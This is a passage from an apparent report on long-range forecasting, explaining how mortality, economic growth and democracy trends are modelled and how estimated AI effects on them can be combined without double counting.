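Each year *k* changes by a constant amount *d*, which is negative when mortality is falling, plus a random shock *e_t*. Suppose *d* is −0.4 and *b* for people in their sixties is 0.05 (invented numbers). The logarithm of their death rate then falls by 0.02 a year, which lowers the death rate by about 2% a year. After 25 years the logarithm has fallen by 0.5 and the death rate by 39%. The forecast interval widens each year because the shocks accumulate. For the United States, Lee and Carter forecast a life expectancy of 86.05 years in 2065, with an interval from 5.6 years below that to 3.9 above. The Social Security actuaries now expect only 85.3 years by 2100.

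The usual estimate of *d* is the change in *k* between the first and last years of data, divided by the number of years between them, so ending the data in a pandemic year makes the trend more pessimistic. The *b* values are fixed, so if they are all positive, a fall in *k* lowers death rates at all ages together. The model therefore cannot reproduce the pattern in the United States after about 2010, when drug overdoses and other causes raised death rates in midlife while older people's death rates kept falling. It also has no term for medicine, income or smoking, so a forecaster who expects AI to change any of these can only adjust *d* by hand.

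IHME, the Seattle health institute, does include such causes. Kyle Foreman and colleagues (2018), in *The Lancet*, forecast deaths from 250 causes in 195 countries up to 2040. They first projected 79 *drivers* of health, such as smoking, body weight, air pollution and vaccine coverage, mostly by continuing past rates of change. They then forecast deaths from each cause in three parts. The first is the effect of the risk factors and treatments known to influence it. The second is an underlying trend linked to a country's development, which they measured by income, education and fertility among women under 25. The third is a statistical term for whatever the other two miss.

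In the reference forecast, global life expectancy rises by 4.4 years between 2016 and 2040 for both men and women. A "better health" scenario and a "worse health" scenario assume that the drivers change at rates near the top or the bottom of what countries achieved in the past. Men gain 7.8 years in the better scenario and lose 0.4 in the worse one. For the United States, the reference forecast is 79.8 years in 2040, little more than a year above the 2016 level.

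IHME's 2024 *Lancet* forecast extended the work to 204 countries and to 2050, and used data that included the Covid-19 pandemic. In the forecast, global life expectancy rises from 73.6 years in 2022 to 78.1 in 2050, and countries that start lower generally gain more. Healthy life expectancy, which counts only years in good health, rises from 64.8 to 67.4, so people spend more years ill. IHME's figure of 80.4 years for the United States in 2050 comes from companion work on American states.

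Projecting each cause separately tends to make forecasts more pessimistic, as the demographer John Wilmoth pointed out in 1995. Suppose two diseases each kill 100 people a year, and deaths from one fall by 3% a year while deaths from the other rise by 1%. Total deaths fall by 1% at first, and continuing that rate for 50 years leaves 121 deaths a year. Projecting the two diseases separately gives 186, because the growing disease comes to cause most of the deaths. The second figure is right if nobody finds a way to treat the growing disease, but people tend to work hardest on diseases that are getting worse. Effective weight-loss drugs now exist, for example, so IHME's forecast of rising obesity may be too pessimistic.

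### The economy

Official growth projections usually add up a few components. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) builds its projections from the number of workers, the amount of capital and how efficiently workers use it. Its estimates of the number of workers come largely from population forecasts. For efficiency, it assumes that poorer countries gradually catch up with richer ones, at a pace that depends on their policies and institutions. *The Long View* (2018), by Yvan Guillemette and David Turner, projected that world growth would slow from about 3.5% a year to 2% by 2060, mainly because of ageing populations and slower growth in large developing countries such as China.

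The 2025 US Social Security Trustees Report assumes long-run productivity growth of 1.63% a year, with alternatives of 1.33% and 1.93%. Over 50 years, productivity rises 2.2-fold at the middle rate, 1.9-fold at the lower and 2.6-fold at the higher. Readers could easily mistake these alternatives for the range of plausible outcomes.

Ulrich Müller, James Stock and Mark Watson (2022) estimated such a range in *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting*. They used GDP per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017, and concentrated on slow movements so that recessions would not distort the results. In simplified form, the model is

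*y(i,t) = f(t) + c(i,t)*

where *y(i,t)* is the logarithm of GDP per person in country *i* in year *t*, *f(t)* is a component that all countries share, and *c(i,t)* is how far the country stands above or below it. Some countries close that gap over time, others do so extremely slowly, and some move together in groups. By simulating the model many times, Müller and colleagues produced a set of possible paths for all 113 countries over the next century. These paths are useful in a joint forecast because they keep the links between countries.

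Even with all this data, their century-long intervals are very wide. *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth*, by Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus (2018), compared an expert survey with an earlier statistical method of the same family. Its median forecast for growth in world GDP per person from 2010 to 2100 was 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. At 2.1%, people in 2100 would be 6.5 times as rich as in 2010. With growth one standard deviation lower, they would be 2.4 times as rich, and with growth one standard deviation higher, 17 times.

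Long-run growth rates rarely change, and economists are slow to notice when they do. Productivity growth fell in most rich countries in the early 1970s, and a forecaster working in 1970 from the previous 20 years of data would have missed it. The wide intervals partly account for changes like that. They account less well for the possibility that AI could make the world economy grow by 10% or more a year for decades, because nothing in the data from 1900 to 2017 resembles that. A forecaster who thinks such growth is likely needs arguments from outside the model.

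### Democratic institutions

Measuring democracy is harder than counting deaths, and most of the data are expert judgements. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks several thousand experts detailed questions about the countries they know, such as how far the government censors the media. Experts usually answer on a scale with four or five levels, and V-Dem aims for at least five experts per question. A statistical model then combines their answers into a score with an uncertainty interval. It adjusts for experts who are harsher or less consistent than others, using their ratings of invented countries to help compare them.

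V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and has five components: clean elections, freedom of association, freedom of expression, voting rights and elected officials. The index is the average of two numbers. One is a weighted average of the components, with a weight of a quarter for each of the first three and an eighth for each of the other two. The other is the product of all five, so a low score on one component reduces what the others contribute. If all five components are at 0.9, the weighted average is 0.9 and the product is 0.59, which gives an index of 0.75. If clean elections alone then drops to 0.3, the weighted average falls to 0.75, the product to 0.20 and the index to 0.47.

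The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), the research arm of *The Economist*'s publisher, scores 167 countries and territories from 0 to 10 on how democratic they are. Its analysts answer 60 questions, partly using opinion surveys, and score most answers 0, 0.5 or 1. The EIU groups the questions into five categories, including civil liberties and political culture, and averages the category scores. It classifies countries scoring above 8 as full democracies and those scoring 4 or less as authoritarian regimes.

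The EIU's world average democracy score fell from 5.52 in 2006 to 5.17 in 2024, or about 0.02 a year. Extending that line gives roughly 4.7 in 2050, which may be a tolerable guess because changes in individual countries partly cancel out. Extending a single country's trend is of little use. Myanmar's score fell from 3.04 in 2020 to 1.02 after the army seized power in February 2021. That drop was about a hundred times the world average's yearly decline, and a straight line through Myanmar's earlier scores would not have predicted it. The shift toward democracy when eastern Europe's communist governments collapsed in 1989 was just as abrupt.

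Suppose a country scores 0.7 on V-Dem's index and has a 2% chance each year of a coup or takeover that cuts its score to 0.2, with no recovery (these numbers are invented). After 25 years, it has a 60% chance of still scoring 0.7 and a 40% chance of scoring 0.2. A forecast that averages the two outcomes gives 0.5, which the country won't score in either case. Forecasting the probability of a breakdown is more informative. Richard Morgan, Andreas Beger and Adam Glynn did this for V-Dem in 2019, estimating each country's risk over the following two years. Such estimates can't just be extended to 2050, though, because a country's risk changes with its economy, its leaders and its neighbours.

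Researchers also disagree about whether the slow drift is real. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Andrew Little and Anne Meng (2024) looked at more objective signs, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little evidence of a worldwide decline in the past decade. They suggested that the experts who rate countries may have become more pessimistic. V-Dem's researchers dispute this, and objective signs can miss a government that wins real elections after taking over the television stations. A forecaster who extends the trend may still be projecting the experts' growing pessimism.

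### Counting the same progress twice

Baselines drawn from past data already contain the effects of past technology. Antibiotics, statins and heart surgery helped lower the death rates that the Lee-Carter model extends, and computers contributed to the productivity growth that the trustees started from. If AI contributes as much in the next 25 years as other inventions did in the last 25, it may just sustain the baseline trend. A joint forecast should add only the part of AI's effect that exceeds that contribution.

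The trustees' intermediate assumption is that death rates fall by 0.73% a year. Suppose, using invented numbers, that new medical technology accounts for 0.40 points of that, and other causes, such as less smoking and better education, account for the remaining 0.33. Suppose also that AI raises the contribution of medical technology from 0.40 to 0.60 points. The correct addition to the trustees' rate is then 0.20 points, because adding the whole 0.60 would count ordinary medical progress twice.

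| Forecast | Yearly fall in death rates | Total fall over 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.73% | 16.7% |
| Baseline plus AI's extra effect | 0.93% | 20.8% |
| Baseline plus all medical progress with AI | 1.33% | 28.4% |

Double counting makes AI's contribution look almost three times as large, 11.7 percentage points instead of 4.1. Nobody can directly observe the 0.40 points attributed to past medical technology. If the true figure were only 0.20, the correct addition would double to 0.40. Forecasters should therefore state what share they assumed and try others. Cause-by-cause models have the same problem, because their underlying trends still reflect medical advances that no listed driver captures. A forecaster using IHME's model could also count AI twice by raising a country's income to reflect an AI boom and then adding a separate health gain that already includes the benefits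 of being richer.

Capability baselines have the same problem now that AI systems help build their successors. If METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic, the trend in the company's scores since October 2025 already includes that help. A forecaster who extends this trend and then multiplies by 1.9 to account for AI-assisted research counts the help twice. Applying the multiplier to the slower trend from before October 2025 would avoid this, but any further acceleration would still need a separate estimate.

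## How a change in AI capability is turned into a change in outcomes

Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is about the five to ten years after someone builds what he calls powerful AI, a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can run as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei describes his predictions as guesses, and as chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, he has a commercial interest in people expecting great things from AI. But the essay includes a useful list of reasons why far more intelligence might not bring far more progress.

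Amodei argues that a laboratory may gain little from more intelligence if something else is holding it up, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He names five things that could limit progress. First, physical processes take time, since cells need days to grow and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Second, data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas but too few measurements to choose between them. Third, some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Fourth, people impose constraints through laws, habits and fears, which Amodei thinks have held back nuclear power. Fifth, no amount of intelligence can change physical laws, such as the limit set by the speed of light.

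Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen over time. For example, AI might develop cell tests that replace slower tests on live animals. In a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one participant doubts that anyone can be confident that such bottlenecks are unavoidable. That seems fair, but a forecaster still has to estimate how quickly each one will loosen.

A response function quantifies limits like these, and much of the disagreement about AI's effects is about those numbers. Karger and colleagues broke down experts' disagreement about the long-run economy and found that it came mostly from different beliefs about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI would progress.

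### Tasks and cost savings

Economists have the most developed response functions. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which links savings in individual tasks to the output of the whole economy. Suppose bookkeeping takes up 5% of an economy's costs and AI makes it 20% cheaper. The same books now use up 1% less of the economy's resources. People can use what they have saved to produce something else of about the same value, so output rises by about 1%. In general,

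*productivity gain ≈ share of the economy in the affected tasks × average cost saving*

In the 2024 working-paper version, Acemoglu estimated that AI could help with tasks making up 19.9% of the economy, and that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years. That leaves 4.6% of the economy. For the saving, he took an average cut in labour costs of 27% from experiments in which workers used AI tools. Labour accounts for a little over half the cost of the tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives

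*0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066*

or a gain of 0.66% over ten years, which is about 0.07 percentage points a year. He then lowered the estimate to a little over half a percent, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn and many of the remaining tasks are harder.

AI capability affects this result only through the inputs, and they describe the AI of a few years ago. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, and the savings come from trials of early chatbots. If firms could profitably use AI for all the exposed tasks, the ten-year gain would be 2.9%. If the labour saving also doubled, the gain would be 5.7%. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of Acemoglu's choices and arrived at about 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times his figure, according to Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

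Small decisions about what to count also affect the estimate. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies Acemoglu's formula but treats a job as exposed only if AI could automate at least half of its activities. A slight improvement in AI could raise that share from 49% to 51% for a large occupation, and the whole occupation would then count as exposed. The real effect would presumably be much smoother.

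Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes. It uses a task's current share of spending, which changes if AI makes the task almost free. For a large change in capability, a forecaster needs to know how the value of cheap tasks changes when expensive ones are still in short supply.

### Bottlenecks

Suppose that half of the economy's output comes from tasks AI can automate and half from tasks it can't. Economists describe how easily one kind of task can make up for a shortage of the other with a number called the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ. Above 1, an abundance of one goes a long way towards replacing the other. Below 1, the economy needs both, and a shortage of either holds back the whole. If *x* is how many times more the automated tasks produce than before, and total output *Y* starts at 1, the standard formula is

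*Y = (0.5 × x^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.5)^(σ/(σ−1))*

With σ at 0.5, both exponents become −1, and the formula simplifies to

*Y = 1 / (0.5/x + 0.5)*

If half the work is automated, a tenfold gain in those tasks cuts the time they take from 0.5 of the original total to 0.05. The other half still takes 0.5, so the overall gain is 1 / (0.05 + 0.5), or 1.82. Even an unlimited gain in the automated tasks would only double the overall speed, because the rest of the work would take as long as before.

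| Elasticity of substitution | Output after a tenfold gain in half of tasks | Output after an unlimited gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.16 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.33 | no limit |

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports that Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.2. At that value, infinitely productive machines in half of all tasks would raise output by only 19%. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) also cites 19% from Jones, as the gain from AI that replaces all cognitive labour.

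Computers provide the best evidence for a low elasticity. A desktop machine today has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year. Jones (2026) explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert a matrix extremely fast, but people must still decide which matrix to invert. This evidence is weaker if AI can also choose the matrix, because computers became much better at only a limited range of tasks, and AI might widen that range.

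In the formula, the maximum gain in output depends heavily on *s*, the share of tasks that AI can do. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited automation can multiply output by at most 1 / (1 − *s*). That is 2 when AI can do half of the tasks, 10 when it can do 90% and 100 when it can do 99%. Two forecasters could agree about nearly every task and still differ tenfold in their estimates of this maximum because one of them thinks that plumbing, nursing and a few other jobs will not be automated. Epoch AI's GATE model uses a production function of the same family.

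### Moving workers and automating research

The calculation above leaves the same number of people in the tasks that AI can't do. But if AI takes over half of the economy's work, the people who used to do it could move to the other half. Suppose each half employed the same number of people, everyone moves, and the newcomers are as productive as those already there. The output of the non-automated tasks then doubles, and the formula becomes

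*Y = 1 / (0.5/x + 0.5/2)*

If workers can move between jobs, a tenfold gain multiplies output by 3.3 instead of 1.82, and an unlimited gain multiplies it by 4 instead of 2. These figures are on the high side, because a bookkeeper needs years of training to become a nurse and the hospital would also need more beds. Over a decade or two, though, a model in which no workers move is probably too pessimistic.

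Economists can estimate the elasticity from past data, but the estimate may not reveal a bottleneck. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* makes this objection to an argument that automating remote work could greatly increase output, which depends on a very high elasticity of substitution between remote and non-remote tasks. A single number for the whole economy can hide differences within each group. For example, offices might easily replace face-to-face meetings with video calls, while no amount of remote work replaces an electrician. The average elasticity would look high until electricians were fully booked and their work began to limit output.

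In Jones and Tonetti's model, people or machines can perform any given task, and firms switch to machines once they become cheaper for it. Over the past 70 years, machine productivity in a typical task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than human productivity. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of their later productivity growth would have disappeared, even with machines improving at the same pace. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks firms automated and when, a method they call "heroic", so the exact percentage deserves some caution. Still, the result suggests that forecasters should pay more attention to which new tasks AI can take on than to how much better it gets at old ones.

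The model also includes research. New ideas improve machines, which then take over more tasks, including some of the tasks involved in producing ideas. This makes growth accelerate, but how much depends on which historical pattern the model follows. If AI continues the pattern of American business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the entire economy develop like the computer industry, income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. This is impossible in reality and means only that growth has become faster than the equations can describe. Most of that acceleration comes late, after machines have taken over the last tasks that were limiting the rest of the economy.

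Bayesian Investor objects that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest of Jones's scenarios discussed there. In Jones and Tonetti's model, people invent new ways of doing old tasks (a tractor instead of an ox) but no new tasks. They acknowledge that allowing for new goods would be worth exploring. Doing so might not speed up growth, because in a model where every task is essential, each new task is also a possible bottleneck. The objection is stronger if AI lets companies redesign a product to remove the slow step.

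Jones points out that bottlenecks do not slow harm the way they slow growth in output. If every part of a system is essential, an attacker needs to break only one. AI that is far better than people at writing software might add little to output if hospitals and building sites still work at their old pace, but a criminal could use it to hack the financial system.

### Diffusion curves

The bottleneck formula gives the gain once AI is in use wherever it can help. To find the gain in a particular year, modellers usually multiply by the share of the economy that has adopted it, and many assume that this share follows a logistic, or S-shaped, curve:

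*A(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))*

Here *A(t)* is the share of adopters in year *t*, *L* is the ceiling it approaches, *r* is the speed of adoption, and *t₀* is the year when adoption reaches half the ceiling. Growth is nearly exponential at first because each adopter gives others a chance to learn about the technology. It slows when few potential adopters are left.

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. The share using it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. If every firm eventually adopts AI, a logistic curve through those two figures reaches 50% in late 2029 and about 95% at the start of 2035. If only half ever do, the curve reaches 36% in late 2029 and 49% at the start of 2035. More data from the early years would not help much in estimating the share of firms that will eventually adopt AI, because the two curves hardly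 differ until growth begins to slow. A forecaster has to estimate that share by considering what kind of work the firms not yet using AI do.

The measured share of firms using AI also depends on how the survey question is worded. In late 2025 the Census Bureau broadened its question to cover the use of AI in any business function, and the share rose to about 18%, a bigger increase than in the previous two years combined. Both versions count a firm where one person drafts advertisements with a chatbot the same as a firm that has rebuilt its operations around AI. Multiplying an economic gain by the share of firms using AI will therefore overstate the effect in the early years, when most adopters are still experimenting. The share of working hours in which people use AI would be a better multiplier, though it doesn't measure how much they get done in those hours.

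### From a discovery to a longer life

Amodei is most confident about biology. He thinks the field makes about one major discovery a year, such as a new way to edit genes or measure cells, and that these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. He thinks AI could make them at least ten times as often. His evidence is that a few scientists make many of them, and that they often could have come years earlier. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. He concludes that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He doubts it could fit a century into one year, because some experiments have to be done one after another and take a fixed time.

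A drug discovery lengthens lives only after the drug has passed its trials and reached patients. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, found that drugs entering human trials between 2011 and 2020 had a 7.9% chance of approval, and that approval took 10.5 years on average. At that pace, a drug entering trials in 2030 would reach patients around 2040. Even if trials got no faster, AI could help by choosing better drugs to test. Only 29% of drugs got through phase 2, in which researchers first seriously test whether a drug works. If AI raised this to 50%, the overall success rate would rise from 7.9% to 13.6%.

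Amodei expects the trials to get faster too. He argues that most are slow because they have to measure the small benefits of weak drugs, and that a drug with a large effect needs fewer patients and less debate. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines for Covid-19 in nine months. He thinks that running many trials at once, each lasting about a year, would make it possible to transform medicine within a decade. Trials that short are plausible for infections, where a trial with thousands of volunteers can show within months whether a vaccine works. They are much less plausible for a drug meant to prevent Alzheimer's disease in healthy 50-year-olds, unless researchers find an early sign in the body that reliably predicts who will get it. Amodei thinks research on ageing needs reliable markers too.

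Amodei says that people generally get effective medicines once they exist, but the US experience with hepatitis C is a reason for caution. Since late 2013, doctors have had pills that cure more than nine in ten patients within a few months. In 2023, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that only about a third of Americans who had tested positive over the previous decade showed evidence of having cleared the virus. The pills were expensive, insurers restricted them, and many patients had no regular doctor. Amodei guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries in 5 to 10 years, which he says would take a huge effort.

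To turn fewer deaths into years of life expectancy, demographers use a *life table*. They start with 100,000 imaginary newborns and apply this year's death rates one age at a time, recording how many are still alive at each birthday. Adding up all the years these people live and dividing by 100,000 gives period life expectancy. A *cause-elimination* life table repeats the calculation after subtracting one cause of death:

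*death rate without cancer at age x = m(x) − m_cancer(x)*

Suppose people between 65 and 75 die at a rate of 1.8% a year, and cancer accounts for 0.5 percentage points of this (rounded figures, close to recent American ones). Of 100,000 people alive at 65, about 83,500 reach 75. Without cancer, the rate is 1.3% and about 87,800 reach 75. The extra 4,300 people then face heart disease, strokes and dementia in their late seventies and eighties, so most of them gain years rather than decades.

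Repeating this calculation for every age gives a surprisingly small total. In a 1990 paper in *Science*, Jay Olshansky, Bruce Carnes and Christine Cassel found that eliminating all cancer would add a little over three years to American life expectancy. Cancer still causes about a fifth of deaths in the United States, and about three years is still a reasonable estimate. The method assumes that people saved from cancer are as healthy as everyone else their age. Many of them would be smokers with damaged hearts and lungs, so the true gain may be a little lower.

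A forecaster should therefore add the full three years only for a complete cure that reaches everyone. If AI led to cures for half of cancer deaths by 2050 and the cures reached two-thirds of patients, cancer deaths would fall by a third and life expectancy would rise by about one year. Part of that gain is already included in any baseline that continues the recent decline in cancer death rates, which Amodei notes is about 2% a year. Over 25 years, that decline would lower the cancer death rate by 40%, so a complete cure in 2050 would add somewhat less than two years to the baseline life expectancy.

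The same 2% can be used to check Amodei's forecast. He thinks cancer deaths could fall by 95% or more. A century of decline at 2% a year would cut the death rate by 87%, and a 95% cut would take nearly 150 years, so AI would have to do more than compress a century of progress. He also suggests that life expectancy could double to 150. Curing individual diseases, however many, would not come close to that, because people who escape one disease of old age soon get another. For the same reason, curing several at once adds more than the sum of the separate gains, but a doubling would require treatments that slow ageing itself.

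### Institutions

Forecasters of institutional trends have no equivalent of the life table, which lets demographers estimate the effect of a cure from counts of deaths. They cannot calculate from a measurement of AI capability how many points a country will gain or lose on a democracy index. Even the direction is unclear, because a dissident can use an AI system to organise protests and a government can use the same system to find the protesters. There are few comparable technologies in history to learn from, and governments, voters and companies change their behaviour when they see what a new technology can do.

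Amodei sees no strong reason to believe that AI will favour democracy and peace in the way he expects it to favour health, and he worries that it could improve propaganda and surveillance. He hopes that richer, healthier and better-educated people would demand more freedom, and that AI could help governments deliver services and reduce bias in the courts. His more hopeful outcome depends on democracies having the most powerful AI, which is a political assumption that does not follow from AI capability.

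Modellers often predict a country's democracy score from its income and education, because richer and better-educated countries tend to be more democratic. An AI boom that raised income would then raise the predicted score. But *Income and Democracy* (Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson and Yared, 2008) found that the link between income and democracy disappeared after accounting for lasting differences between countries. Countries that grew richer did not, on the whole, become more democratic as a result. The link may reflect older differences in history and institutions, so a forecaster who relies on it could wrongly predict that an AI boom will make a country more democratic.

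Another approach is to ask experts how AI would change the risk of a particular event. In the earlier invented example, a country has a 2% yearly risk of a coup or takeover, or 40% over 25 years. If experts think AI-assisted surveillance will raise the yearly risk by half, to 3%, the risk over 25 years rises to 53%. If they think better services and a freer flow of information will halve the yearly risk, to 1%, the risk over 25 years falls to 22%. The multiplier is still someone's judgement, but writing it down lets other people dispute it.

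*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, explains why adding up separate effects like these could be misleading. Companies, cultures and governments have served people's interests partly because they needed people. Companies needed workers and customers, ideas spread only if people wanted to repeat them, and governments needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI replaces people in these roles, the economy, culture and the state could each come to serve people's interests less. This could happen even if no AI system seizes power and no company behaves unusually badly, because competition pushes organisations to replace people with cheaper AI.

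People normally use one institution to correct another. Voters can ask the government to regulate companies, for example, and journalists can expose government abuses. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these corrections could weaken together. Companies that earn most of their money from AI could spend some of it lobbying against regulation. A government that no longer depends on taxes from wages would have less reason to listen to workers. If AI systems also produce most of the news and entertainment, people may find it harder to see what they are losing or to agree on what to do about it.

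A small calculation shows why the strength of these links matters (the numbers are invented, and Kulveit and colleagues offer no such estimates). Suppose AI directly reduces people's influence over the economy, culture and the state by 10 points each on a 100-point scale, and every point lost in one system costs each of the other two a further 0.2 points. The total loss *T* in each system is then

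*T = 10 + 0.4T*

which gives 16.7 points. If the spillover is 0.4 points instead of 0.2, the loss is 50 points. At 0.5 the losses keep feeding one another until people have no influence left. A forecaster who estimated the three effects separately would get 10 points in every case.

Nobody has measured these spillovers, and some forces work against them. People can still vote after losing their jobs, and they may vote for higher taxes on AI companies. Many also own shares in these companies, directly or through their pensions. Oil-producing states are a partial precedent, because their governments can also fund themselves without taxing much of the population. Several are harsh autocracies, but Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one. Kulveit and colleagues suggest monitoring how much influence people keep, and a practical first step would be to track the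 sources of government revenue. Income and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, and most of that comes from wages.

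## Making the forecasts of different trends fit together

A planner could collect the best available forecast of every trend and still end up describing a world that can't happen. Suppose that three futures are equally likely (the numbers are invented):

| Future | Economic growth per year | Life expectancy | Democracy score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 82 | 0.8 |
| B | 2% | 80 | 0.5 |
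| C | 5% | 88 | 0.7 |
| Median of each column | 2% | 82 | 0.7 |

Each figure in the bottom row comes from a different future, so the row as a whole cannot come true. A government that planned for it would expect future B's tax revenue, future A's pensioners and future C's elections. The mismatch is usually milder when forecasts cover more possibilities, but a list of medians still doesn't show which values go together. To show this, a forecaster needs a *joint distribution*, which gives the probability of each combination of outcomes.

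### Two outcomes with a shared cause

Suppose that rapid AI progress has a probability of 0.2 and slow progress 0.8. Under rapid progress, a country has a 0.7 chance of a large health gain and a 0.25 chance of democratic backsliding. Under slow progress, the chances are 0.2 and 0.05. (These numbers are invented too.) Averaging over the two scenarios gives

*P(health gain) = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.30*

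*P(backsliding) = 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.09*

Someone who saw only these two results might multiply them and put the chance of both at 0.027. But both outcomes are more likely when AI advances rapidly, so they tend to occur in the same futures. The correct calculation multiplies within each scenario first:

*P(both) = 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.035 + 0.008 = 0.043*

That is about 60% higher than 0.027, even though neither outcome affects the other in this example. They are connected only because both depend on AI progress. If a large health gain occurs, the estimated chance of backsliding therefore rises from 9% to 14%.

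A large health gain and backsliding could also be connected within a scenario. For example, a government that delivers much better medicine might find it easier to postpone elections. If the chance of backsliding under rapid progress is 0.30 with a large health gain and about 0.13 without one, its overall chance in that scenario is still 0.25, but the chance of both outcomes across all scenarios rises to 0.050. If we knew only that the overall chance is 0.30 for the health gain and 0.09 for backsliding, and nothing about how they are connected, the chance of both could be anywhere from 0 to 0.09.

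These connections also affect how uncertain a total is. Longer lives make a public pension programme more expensive, while faster productivity growth makes it easier to afford. Suppose that uncertainty about either one would give the programme's cost a standard deviation of 10%. Together they give

*√(10² + 10² + 2 × ρ × 10 × 10)*

where *ρ* is the correlation between their effects on cost. If the effects are unrelated, the combined figure is 14%. If they always push costs in the same direction, it is 20%. An AI boom that brought both longer lives and faster productivity growth would make them partly cancel, and a correlation of −0.5 gives 10%.

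### Sampling whole futures

Climate researchers have worked on this problem for years, because a country's carbon emissions depend on several trends at once:

*emissions = population × GDP per person × emissions per dollar of GDP*

This equation is called the Kaya identity, and the last term is *carbon intensity*. Raftery, Zimmer and colleagues used it to forecast emissions country by country in *Less Than 2 °C Warming by 2100 Unlikely* (2017). They took population from the United Nations' probabilistic projections and estimated GDP per person and carbon intensity together, from data for 1960 to 2010.

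*Long-term probabilistic temperature projections for all locations* describes the sampling steps in a later use of the same method. The researchers draw a possible future population for each country, then draw its GDP per person and carbon intensity as a pair. They multiply the three numbers to get each country's emissions and add these up. Repeating this many times gives a probability distribution for global emissions, from which they calculate warming. The 2017 forecast gave a 90% chance of warming between 2 and 4.9 °C this century, according to Eco-Business' *Earth likely to warm more than two degrees by 2100*.

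Drawing GDP per person and carbon intensity as a pair matters because growth may bring cleaner technology. If GDP per person is 50% higher than expected and carbon intensity is 30% lower, emissions per person are 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05 times the expected level. If a forecaster drew the two separately, a draw could just as easily combine 50% higher GDP per person with 30% higher carbon intensity, which gives 1.95 times the expected level. Too many such draws would make the forecast range too wide.

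Rennert, Prest and colleagues (2021) extended this kind of sampling to the year 2300 in *The Social Cost of Carbon*. They were working with Resources for the Future, a research institute, to estimate the cost of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The gas stays in the atmosphere for so long that they needed projections of population, economic growth and emissions for almost three centuries.

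Rennert and colleagues began with population. They took the UN's method, which simulates births and deaths in each country many times, and extended it from 2100 to 2300. They asked nine demographers to review the results, and the demographers found the range for birth rates too narrow. The lower end of the model's 95% interval for the world average in 2300 was 1.66 children per woman, and the demographers considered 1.2 more plausible. After Rennert and colleagues widened the range, the median forecast for 2300 was 7.5 billion people, with a 90% interval from 2.8 to 20.5 billion.

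Earlier scenarios by other demographers ranged from zero to 86 billion people in 2300. Rennert and colleagues attribute these extremes partly to the assumption that all countries move in the same direction at once. A forecast can be wrong because it ignores the links between trends or because it assumes that those links are perfect.

For economic growth, they started with 2,000 sets of country-by-country paths from Müller, Stock and Watson's statistical model. They also interviewed ten growth experts for about two hours each. The experts first gave ranges for eleven quantities that the interviewers already knew, so that experts with more accurate and informative ranges could count for more. The experts then gave ranges for average income in the OECD's mostly rich member countries in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300.

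Rennert and colleagues combined the two sources by changing the probability of each path but not the path itself, so if Brazil and Mexico grow together in a path, they still do afterwards. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 paths exceed some level of income, which gives that outcome a 10% probability. If the experts' combined answer is 4%, each of the 200 paths gets a weight of 0.0002 instead of 0.0005, and the other paths get slightly more. The experts' influence increased from none in 2030 to full weight in 2200.

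Rennert and colleagues then drew 10,000 combinations of a population path and a growth path. They drew the two independently, so a future with unusually fast growth was no more likely than any other to have an unusually large or small population.

Emissions were forecast last, and they did depend on growth. Ten other experts gave ranges for carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry for each of five paths of GDP per person. For each of the 10,000 futures, the computer picked a random percentile, say the 80th, and looked up the experts' 80th percentile for the GDP per person in that future. If GDP per person was halfway between two of the five paths, and the experts' 80th percentiles for those paths were 40 and 50 billion tonnes, the result was 45 billion.

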